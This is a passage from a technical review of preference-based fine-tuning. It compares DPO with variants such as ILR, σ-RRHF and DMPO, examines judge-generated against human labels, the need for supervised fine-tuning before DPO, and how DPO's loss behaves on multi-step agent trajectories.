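| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

ILR also beat DPO in the other three settings, and its gains on GSM8K were larger for the 70-billion-parameter model. The second row of the table is a control in which DPO learned from the same kind of comparison as ILR, between a new response and an old demonstration. Its performance still declined from round to round, so ILR's advantage seems to come from how it uses the comparisons. Two variants of DPO designed for randomly flipped labels reached at most 35.3% in the last round. The researchers point out that the judge's errors were systematic rather than random.

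They argue that the demonstrations will improve as long as the judge picks the better response more than half the time. This is true only if the new responses are at least as good as the old ones on average. Suppose that in 100 comparisons exactly one of the two answers is correct, and that the judge is right 55% of the time. If the new answer is correct in 60 cases, the judge makes 33 good replacements and 18 bad ones. If it is correct in only 40, the judge makes 22 good replacements and 27 bad ones, so the data gets worse. As ILR improves the demonstrations, new responses have less of an advantage over them, so the gains should shrink with each round. The slight fall in the fourth round is consistent with this, but a single result is weak evidence.

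The judge is still necessary. When the researchers replaced the same share of demonstrations without asking it, performance fell on every task.

Another version of the comparison used hurried people in place of the small models. Online workers wrote responses to 1,000 instructions, taking one to two minutes over each, and others compared responses in 30 to 60 seconds. One worker who was asked to explain a random forest, a machine learning method, described an actual forest. Another worker later replaced this with the model's correct explanation.

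After two rounds with Llama 3 70B, ILR was ahead of DPO. DPO improved quickly and then levelled off with a small beta, and improved slowly with a large one. This pattern was closest to the earlier runs with bad demonstrations and reliable comparisons, which suggests that people could judge these responses quite well even in a hurry. The human study therefore supports ILR when demonstrations are poor, but it doesn't reproduce the complete failure of DPO under a bad judge. Ye and colleagues did not test PPO with a separate reward model, so their results may not apply to RLHF in general.

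ILR uses comparisons only to decide which text to imitate, and never directly lowers the probability of a response. Hiss and colleagues report related evidence from σ-RRHF, which imitates the top-ranked response and adds a penalty whenever the policy gives a lower-ranked response a higher probability per token. The method reached 39.8% on hard sums. Removing the imitation term reduced this to 6.7%, while removing the ranking penalty lowered it by only about one point. At least in this method, most of the benefit came from copying a good chosen response, and the contrast with worse responses added little.

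Choosing text to imitate can still do harm with some judges, however. On GSM8K, σ-RRHF with the model as its own judge scored 55.4%, far below the 67.8% that the base model scored without this training. ILR has safeguards that σ-RRHF lacks. On mathematics, it considers replacing a demonstration only when the two final answers differ, so the judge never has to rank two correct solutions by style. It also leaves most demonstrations unchanged in each round.

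### Model labels against human labels

The failures described so far involve small or untuned judges, but developers usually use strong ones. Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, compared GPT-4-Turbo and human labels on the same 5,240 conversations. They trained Zephyr-7B with DPO on each set of labels and scored the resulting models on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10.

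With a beta of 0.1, the model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's labels scored 6.99 and the one trained on human labels scored 6.72, slightly below the starting model's 6.75. A GPT-4 grader might favour a model trained on labels from a closely related model, so three annotators also compared the answers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's labels in 63 cases and the one trained on human labels in 46, with 51 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight.

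The finding does not hold when beta changes. Devanathan and colleagues tried eleven values with the human labels, and the best, 0.00625, raised the score to 7.18. They did not tune beta for GPT-4-Turbo's labels because of the cost, so it is unknown which set would score higher if beta were tuned for both. The human labels worked best with a beta far below the usual 0.1, while the self-judged sums needed one far above it.

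When half the labels were flipped in their noise tests, the model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's labels scored 7.08 and the one trained on human labels scored 6.70. If the flips are random, neither set of labels carries any information at this rate, so the two datasets should have been equivalent. But the models differed by 0.38, more than the original gap of 0.27, so the accuracy of the labels probably doesn't explain why the models differed.

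The noise tests also covered conservative DPO (cDPO), a variant with label smoothing that assumes some labels are wrong and aims for a finite margin on each pair. It did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate on these conversations. With 25% of GPT-4-Turbo's labels flipped, it scored 6.31 and plain DPO scored 7.01. After the researchers tuned beta for both methods on human labels with 5% flips, the scores were almost equal (7.06 and 7.08).

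The dataset may have been too small for the labels to matter much. On UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4, DPO scored 7.23 with the original labels, 6.87 with 5% of them flipped, and 6.40 with 50% flipped. The last score is well below the starting model's, so training on this dataset with random labels made the model considerably worse.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared how much human and synthetic preference data a developer can buy for a fixed amount of money. For the synthetic data, an eight-billion-parameter model wrote the responses. Qwen-3-32B then judged each pair 32 times in varying order, and the majority decided the label. These pairs cost about one cent each for general helpfulness and two cents for summarisation, against an estimated $1.30 for a human-labelled pair. A budget of $1,000 therefore buys 769 human pairs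 or about 98,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness.

Three base models of seven or eight billion parameters were trained first with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO on the preference pairs. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared their outputs with reference responses.

Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where both were tested, from $100 to $1,000. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, and then the win rate levelled off or fell. Human data improved the win rate little at these budgets. At $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, it overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never did so on summarisation. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the best win rates on summarisation were 72% for synthetic data and 59% for human data. Dividing $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than using the better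 one alone.

About 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs cost $100, and adding tens of thousands more helped little, which may be the most informative result of this comparison. Banerjee and colleagues think the limit comes from the quality of the data, since one small model wrote every response and one judge labelled them all. Systematic errors would produce such a plateau, because more labels from the same source can't average them out, but so would a lack of variety in the responses.

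The study doesn't show whether the synthetic labels were more accurate than human ones, because the two kinds of data also differed in their prompts and responses, and the chosen responses were also used for SFT. A base model can gain a lot from imitating a tuned model's answers, even if the preference labels are inaccurate. The evaluation also relied on a language model, which may share some preferences with the judge that made the labels. Two of the researchers checked the evaluator's judgments against their own on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarisation, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so their judgments are a weak check on the evaluator.

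Qwen-3-32B was very consistent. On average, 92% of its votes on a helpfulness pair and 88% on a summarisation pair matched the majority. However, consistency is a poor guide to accuracy because a biased judge can be perfectly consistent.

Human labels also have faults. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used human dataset did much worse than another, even after they removed duplicates and restricted its subject matter. When Devanathan and colleagues used DPO to train a model on 100,000 pairs derived from Reddit votes, its score fell from 6.75 to 6.44.

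### When labels from models do harm

Hiss and colleagues' GSM8K experiments come closest to isolating the effect of the label, because they used the same pool of responses throughout and changed only how the responses were ranked. The base model had answered 2,302 questions correctly in all eight attempts. For each question, they took the highest-ranked answer as chosen and the lowest-ranked as rejected.

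| What ranked the answers | Accuracy after DPO |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, a much larger model | 75.5% |
| The base model's certainty about its own words | 71.2% |
| The base model as judge | 69.3% |
| Random order | 67.7% |
| No DPO (base model) | 67.8% |

Training on a good judge's labels gave a score almost eight points higher than training on random labels, even though all the answers were correct. Random labels left the model's score unchanged, whereas near-arbitrary labels seem to have harmed performance on sums at a beta of 0.1. The random labels may have done so little harm because the researchers tuned the settings for each method on GSM8K.

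The base model's judgements were worse than uninformative when measured against Qwen3-30B's. Within each question, the rank correlation between the two models' orderings averaged −0.20, where 1 would mean full agreement and 0 no relationship, and it was zero or negative on 72% of the questions. Random mistakes would have given an average near zero, so the error was systematic. Qwen3-30B can be wrong too, but DPO on its labels did far more for accuracy, so its ordering was clearly the more useful one.

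With DPO, labels that run against a good judge did not make the model worse than random labels did. The model's margin on the pairs stayed near zero throughout training, so it apparently learned little from these labels. σ-RRHF, which has to fit the order of all eight answers and not just the top and bottom ones, fell to 55.4% on the same judge's rankings. The harm a biased judge does therefore depends partly on how strongly the training method pushes the model to reproduce the judge's preferences.

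A poor judge can be useful when something else guarantees that the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. Hiss and colleagues used a program to sort answers to hard arithmetic problems, so that every chosen answer was correct and every rejected one was wrong. When they picked at random from each group, DPO raised the base model's score from 10.6% to 29.6%. The score reached 34.9% when the base model, which could not produce useful labels alone, picked the best correct answer and the worst wrong one.

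The lack of SFT before DPO can't fully explain the earlier collapse to 5.06%, because the same model also skipped SFT here. The comparison is imperfect, since these training sums were as long as the test sums and the earlier ones were shorter. Still, the source of the labels seems to have determined whether DPO helped or hurt.

Whether a labelling rule helps or harms can also depend on the state of the policy. Preferring the answers the model was most certain of raised the base model's accuracy by more than three points. When the researchers applied the same rule to the instruction-tuned version, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.1%. Instruction tuning had already made that model more certain of its words, and the researchers think that increasing its certainty further improved the certainty measure without improving the answers. Even labels from Qwen3-30B raised the instruction-tuned model's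 accuracy by only 0.1 points.

Even correct labels can give poor results if the chosen and rejected responses differ in the wrong way. Lakara and colleagues found that a half-billion-parameter model scored 0.77 for faithfulness when the rejected summaries were lightly damaged, and 0.71 when they were heavily damaged. They suspect that obvious damage teaches the model to recognise the style of the chosen summaries rather than their accuracy. The standard deviation for this model was 0.04, so the difference is only suggestive.

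Labels from a model are most dangerous when the judge is no better at the task than the policy, no program checks the answers, and beta is small enough to let the policy move far from the reference model toward the judge's preferences. A larger beta limits the damage but can't supply information that the labels lack. Before tuning beta, a developer would do well to test the judge on a few hundred pairs of known quality and to run DPO once on the same pairs with random labels. If the judge's labels do no better than the random ones, replacing the judge is a better use of money than tuning beta.

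## Experiments that leave out supervised fine-tuning

The example from Zeng and colleagues showed that DPO's loss can fall to zero while probability moves to a response that appears in no preference pair. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with three responses, all of which the reference model can produce, and a single preference pair that favours the first over the second.

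| Response | Reference model | A policy with zero DPO loss | The policy with zero SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (chosen) | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Second (rejected) | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Third (in no pair) | 50% | 80% | 0% |

The second response now has zero probability, which makes the margin infinite and the DPO loss zero. But the first response has also lost a third of its probability, and everything the two lost has gone to the third response, which could be anything from a better answer to nonsense. SFT on the first response reaches zero loss only if the policy always writes that response.

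Such a shift matters most for a model without supervised fine-tuning, because such a model assigns much of its probability to text that appears in none of the preference pairs, such as a continuation of the question.

### Chosen responses that become less likely

To check whether this happens in real training, Yin and colleagues trained three code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 2,500 preference pairs. Every 100 updates, they measured the average log-probability of different kinds of program for 500 of the prompts. SFT steadily raised this average for the chosen programs. DPO lowered it for every kind of program they tracked, including programs more efficient than the chosen ones, and lowered it most for the rejected programs and their close variants. The lost probability moved to whichever output was already the most likely.

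The chosen programs also became less likely when DPO followed SFT, so SFT doesn't prevent the decline. It probably changes which outputs gain probability instead. After SFT, a model's most likely output is usually a reasonable attempt at the task, whereas a pretrained model's most likely output may not attempt the task.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar shift in a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of a response that the preference data did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model used for PPO also gave some uncovered responses rewards that were too high, but the KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

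The loss allows the chosen response to become less likely, but doesn't require it. If a policy stored a separate score for each response and converted the scores to probabilities, a small gradient step on one pair would always make the chosen response more likely. But a real network uses the same parameters for every response. With the two egg answers, "About six minutes, then into cold water" and "About twelve minutes, then into cold water", DPO raises the probability of "minutes, then into cold water" after "six" and lowers it after "twelve". The network represents these two contexts almost identically, so the updates work against each other, and the correct answer can lose probability along with the wrong one.

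Yin and colleagues conclude that SFT is enough when a program can verify the best answer, as with code correctness, and that DPO is worth adding when there may be a better answer than the chosen one, as with code efficiency. They report that experiments on six code tasks support this. Their argument that SFT is enough for correctness is not conclusive, because most programming problems have many correct solutions, and probability that leaves one may move to another.

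### Why the rejected response falls faster

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, explain the uneven changes from the loss itself. Let a be the chosen response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and b the same ratio for the rejected response. The DPO loss for the pair is then

loss = − log [ a^β / (a^β + b^β) ]

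The weight of the pair, σ(−margin), equals b^β / (a^β + b^β). Differentiating the loss gives

- ∂loss/∂a = − β · weight / a
- ∂loss/∂b = β · weight / b

The derivative of the loss with respect to a, the chosen response's ratio, is b/a times the size of the derivative with respect to b, the rejected response's ratio. Both ratios are 1 at the start of training, so the loss is equally sensitive to each. As a rises and b falls, the loss becomes more sensitive to b. With log-ratios of +2 and −3, a is about 7.4 and b about 0.05, so a small change in b affects the loss about 148 times as much as an equal change in a. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad responses more readily than it teaches the model to write good ones.

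The result depends on measuring changes in probability ratios, because the two derivatives with respect to log-probability always have the same size, β · weight. Training changes a network's parameters, not a and b directly, so the 148-fold difference doesn't predict how fast the two probabilities will change. The paper has no experiments, and the measurements by Yin and colleagues are better evidence that the probabilities of rejected responses fall fastest.

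Feng and colleagues also use the derivatives to explain why DPO depends on good SFT. They plot the loss with the reference probabilities set to 1, so that a and b are the policy's probabilities. A poorly fine-tuned model then starts where both are low and the gradient does little to raise the chosen response's probability. But when DPO starts from its own reference model, as it usually does, every model starts with a and b equal to 1, whatever its quality.

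The starting model matters for a simpler reason: the same log-ratio is worth much more to a response that is already common. Suppose a pretrained model answers in the required format once in 10,000 attempts and makes a typical mistake 10% of the time. Another model has had SFT and does each 10% of the time. If DPO produces log-ratios of +2 and −3 in both, the results are very different:

| | Pretrained model | Model after SFT |
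|---|---|---|
| Required format, before DPO | 0.01% | 10% |
| Required format, after DPO | 0.07% | 74% |
| Typical mistake, after DPO | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| DPO loss at beta 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

The pretrained model has the same DPO loss as the second model, even though it has only stopped making its typical mistake and still almost never answers properly. A supervised loss, the negative log-probability of the chosen response, would be 7.2 for the pretrained model and 0.3 for the second. DPO also gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, even if the margin has grown only because the rejected response has become rare. The gradient that raises the probability of the chosen response can therefore shrink long before the model writes that response regularly.

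Yin and colleagues propose a loss that mixes DPO with SFT and sets DPO's share to the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. Training starts as nearly pure SFT and shifts towards DPO as the chosen responses become more likely, so the supervised initialisation happens within the same run.

### Starting point and reference model

DPO normally uses the SFT model as both the starting point and the reference model, so an experiment that replaces it with a pretrained model usually changes both.

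The model that training starts from determines which responses are likely at first. The reference model determines where each log-ratio is zero, and so how much weight each pair gets. For example, a developer might start from the pretrained model and use the SFT model as the reference. If SFT raised the log-probabilities of the chosen responses more than those of the rejected ones, most margins will be negative at first and most weights will be greater than one half. If the two models are swapped, most margins will be positive at first and most weights will be less than one half.

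Neither arrangement adds a term that depends on the absolute likelihood of the chosen response. Changing only the reference model is therefore unlikely to help if the starting model almost never writes good responses. A developer could test this by running all four combinations, but none of the experiments below includes all four.

If the SFT model also writes the responses in the preference pairs, replacing it changes the training data as well.

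### Code and safety experiments from 2024

Xu and colleagues report the most striking result, from training Code Llama 13B on APPS, a collection of programming problems with automatic tests. For each problem, a model wrote five programs, and the tests labelled each one correct or incorrect. If none was correct, a correct solution from the dataset served as the chosen response. The scores below are the average share of test problems solved by at least one of five attempts.

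| Starting and reference model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Code Llama 13B | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| Code Llama 13B after SFT | 12.8% | 15.1% |

DPO probably destroyed some of the pretrained model's ability to solve the problems. Before any of this training, the model solved about 8.5% of them with a few worked examples in its prompt (an average over the three difficulty levels, weighted by number of problems), although the examples may also have helped it to answer in the right form. A lack of ability can't explain the collapse, since PPO raised the same pretrained model to 13.8%. Wrong labels can't explain it either, because Xu and colleagues describe the test results as nearly perfect feedback.

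The 12.8% for DPO after SFT is barely higher than the SFT model's own score, which was about 12.7% by the same averaging. For the Code Llama models with 7 and 34 billion parameters, DPO scored below the SFT model at every difficulty level. So on these problems, SFT protected the model from damage but did not enable DPO to improve it.

A gap of more than 12 points is too large to be noise. Xu and colleagues also report 12.0% for what appears to be the same DPO run from the SFT model, so differences of under a point mean little. The starting point and the reference model changed together, so it is less clear which change caused the gap. If each starting model wrote its own candidate programs, the pairs changed too. The pretrained model would have written fewer correct programs, so more of its pairs would have consisted of a dataset solution and one of its own failed attempts. DPO could then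 have learned the difference in style between the two sources. PPO also had 16 passes through the data, while DPO had only one because further DPO training made the models worse.

Running SFT before DPO did not stop the model from getting worse on CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems. The preference pairs were correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, and DPO started from a 34-billion-parameter SFT model that solved 15.2% of the test problems. After one pass of DPO, the model solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code. When the pairs were built from programs sampled from the model itself, it solved 3.2%, compared with 22.4% for PPO.

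The safety experiments compare two kinds of SFT. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and then fine-tuned a copy further on safe responses from SafeRLHF, the dataset that supplied the preference pairs. Helpfulness in the table is relative to Beaver, a published model.

| Starting and reference model | Safe responses, DPO | Helpfulness, DPO | Safe responses, PPO | Helpfulness, PPO |
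|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 55.4% | −4.19 | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| SFT on Alpaca, then on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Both models had gone through SFT, so the comparison tests the effect of matching the SFT to the preference data. With the closer match, DPO gained 16.4 points, while PPO's safety score hardly changed. Some of DPO's gain may come from the extra SFT itself, because the second model had learned safe responses before DPO began.

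Changing the pairs had a larger effect than changing the SFT. Xu and colleagues started from the second model and removed the pairs in which both responses were unsafe. This raised the share of safe responses from 71.8% to 80.8% and improved helpfulness. Removing the pairs in which both responses were safe raised the share to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness to −2.86, because those pairs had taught the model which safe answer was more useful. Four rounds of DPO on fresh responses, labelled by a reward model, raised the share to 99.9%.

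### More supervised training before DPO

Later studies mostly vary the amount of SFT instead of leaving it out. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in C and C++ code. They first fine-tuned it on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. They then sampled eight answers to each question from the fine-tuned model, had another language model judge them against the known flaw, and ran DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers.

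The test used pairs of programs, one with a known flaw and one in which developers had fixed it. Each model had to find the flaw in the first and recognise that it was absent from the second. DPO scored 34.9% higher when it started after five passes of SFT than when it started after one. This improvement is relative, equivalent to a rise from 10% to about 13.5%.

The researchers ran the same comparison with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which combines a supervised term with a preference term and has no reference model. ORPO gained only 14.5% from the extra SFT. It beat DPO after one pass but lost to it after five. This fits the mechanism described above, because ORPO's supervised term, which DPO lacks, keeps raising the probability of the chosen response during preference training.

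The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of initialisation, however. The SFT model improved with more passes, so DPO might have produced the same gain each time from a better starting point. The SFT model was also the reference model and the source of the pairs. A question yields a pair only if the eight answers include a right one and a wrong one. A model that is right 5% of the time on every question would produce pairs for about 34% of the questions, while one that is right 15% of the time would produce them for about 73%. More SFT could therefore have helped DPO by giving it more pairs to train on.

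Li and colleagues found that too much SFT limited the gains from later training with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm, because the model explored fewer different answers. SFT can also teach the model mistakes if the demonstrations are unreliable, which made DPO less effective in experiments by Ye and colleagues.

In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, Feng and Pilanci (2026) ran a broader comparison with six models, from 82 million to 8 billion parameters, and four preference datasets. Some runs started from the published model and others from the model after one pass of SFT on the relevant dataset. Feng and Pilanci conclude that DPO needs an SFT start to be effective, and that without one it often does no better than SFT alone. ORPO was again less sensitive to the starting point.

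This design comes closer to isolating the effect of initialisation, since the researchers used the same amount of data in each set-up and averaged three runs for each. But the benchmark scores come from runs that started after SFT, so the size of the effect is unclear. The results also depend heavily on the benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on UltraFeedback, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 7.4% to 18.9%, but lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.0 to 3.9. The paper promotes a rival method, COALA, which trains a small network on top of a frozen language model, and it lists needing less preparation among COALA's advantages.

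In one sample output, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with DPO but no SFT gave a fluent and sensible answer when asked what glucose does in the body. In another, the researchers gave it the opening "After watching the film, I felt" to continue, and it began, "It's wonderful that I felt moved by the film!" The model had picked up the tone of an assistant, but it answered the text instead of continuing it and confused the two speakers. SFT on the format is a direct way to correct such errors.

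### Small models

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) compares OPT-350M with neither SFT nor DPO, with each alone, and with both. The training data came from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. A reward model scored the answers to 50 harmful and 50 ordinary prompts, and Pant set the score thresholds for counting an answer as harmless or helpful.

| Training | Harmless | Helpful | Average |
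|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 22% | 32% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | 52% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% | 55% |

Comparing DPO alone with SFT alone is unfair because SFT made two passes through the data and updated the whole model, while DPO made one pass and trained only a small set of added weights. The two DPO runs make a more informative comparison because they used the same DPO settings. The run that followed SFT scored 14 points higher on average than the run without it.

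DPO added nine points to the untrained model's average but only three to the SFT model's, so the combined model's lead does not mean that DPO worked better after SFT. SFT alone had already added 20 points, which is enough to explain that lead. In this experiment, DPO clearly made the untrained model more helpful without SFT.

The sample is too small to say much more. Each prompt is worth two percentage points, so the fall in harmlessness after DPO amounts to three prompts. Pant also found that the untrained model sometimes gave empty or irrelevant answers, which distorted its harmlessness score. Many pairs in the dataset contained two responses that seemed equally harmful, so poor labels may have made DPO less effective from both starting points.

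DPO can also reach a low training loss without changing a model's behaviour. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe three attempts to use DPO to stop a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. All three failed, two on the first generation of the model and one on the second. In one attempt, the margin during training reached 1.0, which the researchers call perfect, but the model's freely generated answers did not change.

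This is possible because the margin compares two fixed responses, and a model can comply with a harmful request in many other ways. Making one compliant answer less likely can shift its probability to another compliant answer. A refusal that the model almost never writes can become thousands of times more likely and still be too rare to appear.

SFT on safety examples eventually worked. The researchers refined it over three versions and mixed in general data to keep the model from refusing harmless requests. On 218 safety prompts, the lower end of the final model's 95% confidence interval was 94.1%, above the upper end of the interval for each of four other Portuguese models. But SFT on safety examples and DPO used different training data, and comparing them can't show whether DPO would have succeeded after safety SFT. The evidence from the first generation is also limited because its safety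 test had only 16 prompts.

### DPO that worked without SFT

The arithmetic experiments by Hiss and colleagues are the clearest evidence that DPO does not always need SFT. When a program sorted the answers, DPO nearly tripled the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base without prior SFT.

The Qwen base model improved while the pretrained Code Llama collapsed, although a program checked the answers in both cases. The models, tasks and settings differ too much to say firmly why, but the mechanism suggests a possible explanation. Qwen already solved about half of the test sums at least once in eight attempts, so it could supply its own chosen responses, and these were common enough that a moderate log-ratio made them frequent. Even with worked examples in its prompt, Code Llama solved fewer than one problem in ten within five attempts, so many of its chosen responses probably came from outside the model.

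If this explanation is right, DPO needs a starting model that already writes acceptable responses fairly often, and SFT is the usual way to get one. A developer can check whether a model does so before preference training by sampling a few hundred responses and counting how many have the right format and how many are correct. Repeating the count during DPO and tracking the log-probability of the chosen responses would reveal a failure like the Portuguese model's, which the margin alone did not show.

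## Experiments on automatically generated agent trajectories

An agent's trajectory alternates between its actions and the environment's outputs. A developer can run an agent on the same task many times, use a program or a judge to determine which attempts succeeded, and pair a successful trajectory with a failed one. Preference pairs are easy to make this way, but DPO was designed for single responses, and its loss behaves differently on long sequences of actions.

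### The loss for a whole trajectory

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its replies. The environment responds the same way to either model, so its probabilities cancel in the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. The margin is then the summed log-ratios of the actions in the chosen trajectory minus the same sum for the rejected one, all multiplied by beta.

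A stored trajectory is one long text containing both the model's actions and the environment's replies, and a language model assigns probabilities to both. Developers therefore mask the replies, which keeps them in the model's context but excludes them from the loss. Without the mask, DPO would also train the model to write search results and error messages.

The standard derivation also relies on cancelling a term that depends only on the prompt, which is possible because both responses answer the same prompt. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, point out that an agent's prompt changes at every step because it includes everything that has happened so far. If the derivation is applied step by step, each prompt has its own term. Two trajectories share prompts only until they diverge, so the later terms don't cancel.

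How much this matters depends on the environment. If the same action always brings the same reply, a developer can treat the whole trajectory as one long response with one reward. The only normalizing term is then the one for the original task, which cancels as before. This doesn't work when replies are partly random, because the formula for the best policy would also make lucky replies more probable, and the agent can't control things like whether a shop stocks the right shoes.

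Shi and colleagues change what the KL penalty measures. Their version compares how often the policy and the reference model reach each combination of situation and action, and discounts later steps by a factor γ per step. These frequencies add up to one over the whole task, so there is one constant instead of a term for every situation. A 20-step trajectory would still contain more copies of the constant than an 8-step one, so they also divide each trajectory's total by its discounted length. The result is a loss called DMPO (direct multi-turn preference optimisation), which is trajectory-level DPO with a weight on each step:

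weight of step t = (γ^t − γ^T) / (1 − γ^T)

Here T is the number of steps and t counts from zero. The weights fall from 1 at the first step towards zero at the end. The formula printed in the paper lacks a factor of γ^t; the version above follows from the paper's derivation and is consistent with its statement that only the first step counts when γ is zero. Shi and colleagues concede that DMPO in general only approximates the reinforcement learning objective.

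### One label for every step

Suppose a customer-service agent fails a 20-step task because it refunds the wrong item at step 12. Its first 11 steps, such as finding the customer's account and reading the returns policy, were sound. An automatic check correctly marks the failed trajectory as rejected, but DPO then lowers the probability of all 20 actions. The eight steps after the mistake may also have been reasonable, given what had already happened. DPO can therefore push the wrong way on more than half of the steps in a failed attempt, even when every trajectory in the dataset has the right label.

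The harm depends on the other trajectory in the pair. If the successful attempt began with the same 11 actions and received the same replies, the log-ratios for those actions cancel, so only the actions from step 12 onward affect the comparison. If it took a different route, the early log-ratios don't cancel.

Averaging over many attempts also helps. Suppose the agent looks up the account first in 90 of 100 successful trajectories and in 70 of 100 failed ones. At the start of training, when every pair has the same weight, DPO pushes this action up 90 times and down 70 times, so the net push is still upward. It only pushes down on refunding the wrong item. A dataset with one or two attempts per task allows much less averaging.

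DMPO's weights make the problem worse in this example. With γ = 0.9, the 11 sound steps carry 87% of the rejected trajectory's weight and the mistake carries 3%. In plain DPO, if all steps are equally long, the shares are 55% and 5%. Weighting early steps more heavily makes sense when failed trajectories go wrong early or end in many useless steps, but not when the mistake comes late, after a good start.

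### How length enters the margin

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every action token in a chosen trajectory by 0.05, which makes each token about 5% more likely. With a beta of 0.1, a trajectory with 40 action tokens contributes 0.1 × 0.05 × 40 = 0.2 to the margin, while one with 400 tokens contributes 2.

If nothing else in the pair has changed, the short pair still has a weight of 0.45, close to the initial 0.5, while the long pair's weight has fallen to 0.12. The long pair now contributes little to training, though the agent would still act much as it did before. If the long pair's label were wrong and the policy had moved the same distance in the right direction, its margin would be −2 and its weight 0.88. Correct pairs therefore lose most of their weight, and mislabelled pairs approach full weight, after much smaller changes in behaviour when trajectories are long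 than when they are short.

Length also matters when one side of a pair is usually longer. An agent that gets stuck may repeat the same action until it runs out of turns, so failed trajectories are often long. DPO can then build up a large margin by making every token of the long trajectory slightly less likely, without learning where the agent went wrong.

Shi and colleagues tested both losses on three simulated environments: WebShop (buying products that match a description), ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments) and ALFWorld (household tasks). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on expert trajectories, then had these models attempt the training tasks. The expert trajectories served as the chosen examples and the models' attempts as the rejected ones. Many of the attempts contained repeated actions or meaningless words. The researchers used these in what they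 call the noisy setting and removed them in the clean setting. The noise is therefore in the rejected trajectories and not in the labels, since the expert's trajectory is presumably better in both settings.

The table gives the average reward for the Llama model, on a scale from 0 to 1. ETO (exploration-based trajectory optimisation) is an earlier method that applies plain DPO to whole trajectories and repeatedly collects new attempts from the agent.

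| Training | Rejected trajectories | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| DPO | Junk | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.576 |
| DMPO | Junk | 0.666 | 0.619 | 0.584 |
| ETO | Junk removed | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | Junk removed | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |

DPO still improved a little on SFT when the rejected trajectories were junk. In every column, removing the junk raised DMPO's score by more than DMPO's lead over DPO with the junk included. A trajectory that repeats itself is easy to tell from an expert's, so the agent learns little about choosing actions from the pair, even though its label is correct.

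Shi and colleagues also tested the Mistral model on ScienceWorld with the junk trajectories sorted by length into three groups with equal numbers of pairs. DPO's reward fell quickly as the trajectories got longer, while DMPO's stayed steady. This is the expected result if long rejected trajectories dominate the margin.

They also found that on WebShop, a small γ worked best with junk trajectories and a larger one worked best without them. They attribute this to a small γ reducing the influence of later steps. It does so with the weights given above, but with the formula as printed, a small γ would give all steps nearly the same weight. The finding is hard to interpret without knowing which formula the experiments used.

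### Pairs built from single actions

Chen and Yuille's Agentic-DPO, published in July 2026, avoids the problem of one label for many steps by comparing single actions. As described earlier, it pairs the expert's action with the most probable different action among four samples from the student. Both actions respond to the same situation, so the prompt-only term cancels, and a later mistake can't turn a sound step into a rejected one. Training works as follows:

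1. The student has SFT on the expert trajectories. A frozen copy of the result becomes the reference model.
2. The current student proposes actions at steps taken from the expert trajectories, and the method builds the pairs. Nobody carries out the proposed actions, so this needs no environment. If no valid alternative to the expert's action remains, the method skips that step for now.
3. The student trains on the pairs with the DPO loss plus half the usual SFT loss on the expert's action. Chen and Yuille call this extra term the SFT anchor.
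4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for five rounds, so the rejected actions keep up with the student's current mistakes.

Two actions can differ in how they are written as well as in what they do. To keep the student from learning the writing style, the method presents both actions in a pair in the same randomly chosen format. For example, it may put the tool call inside tags or rename "find user" as "lookup customer" throughout. Another variation adds an earlier mistake and its correction to the history without changing the correct next action.

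Actions also differ in length, from a single click to a long reply, so the method lowers beta for long ones:

effective beta = β / √(number of tokens in the longer action)

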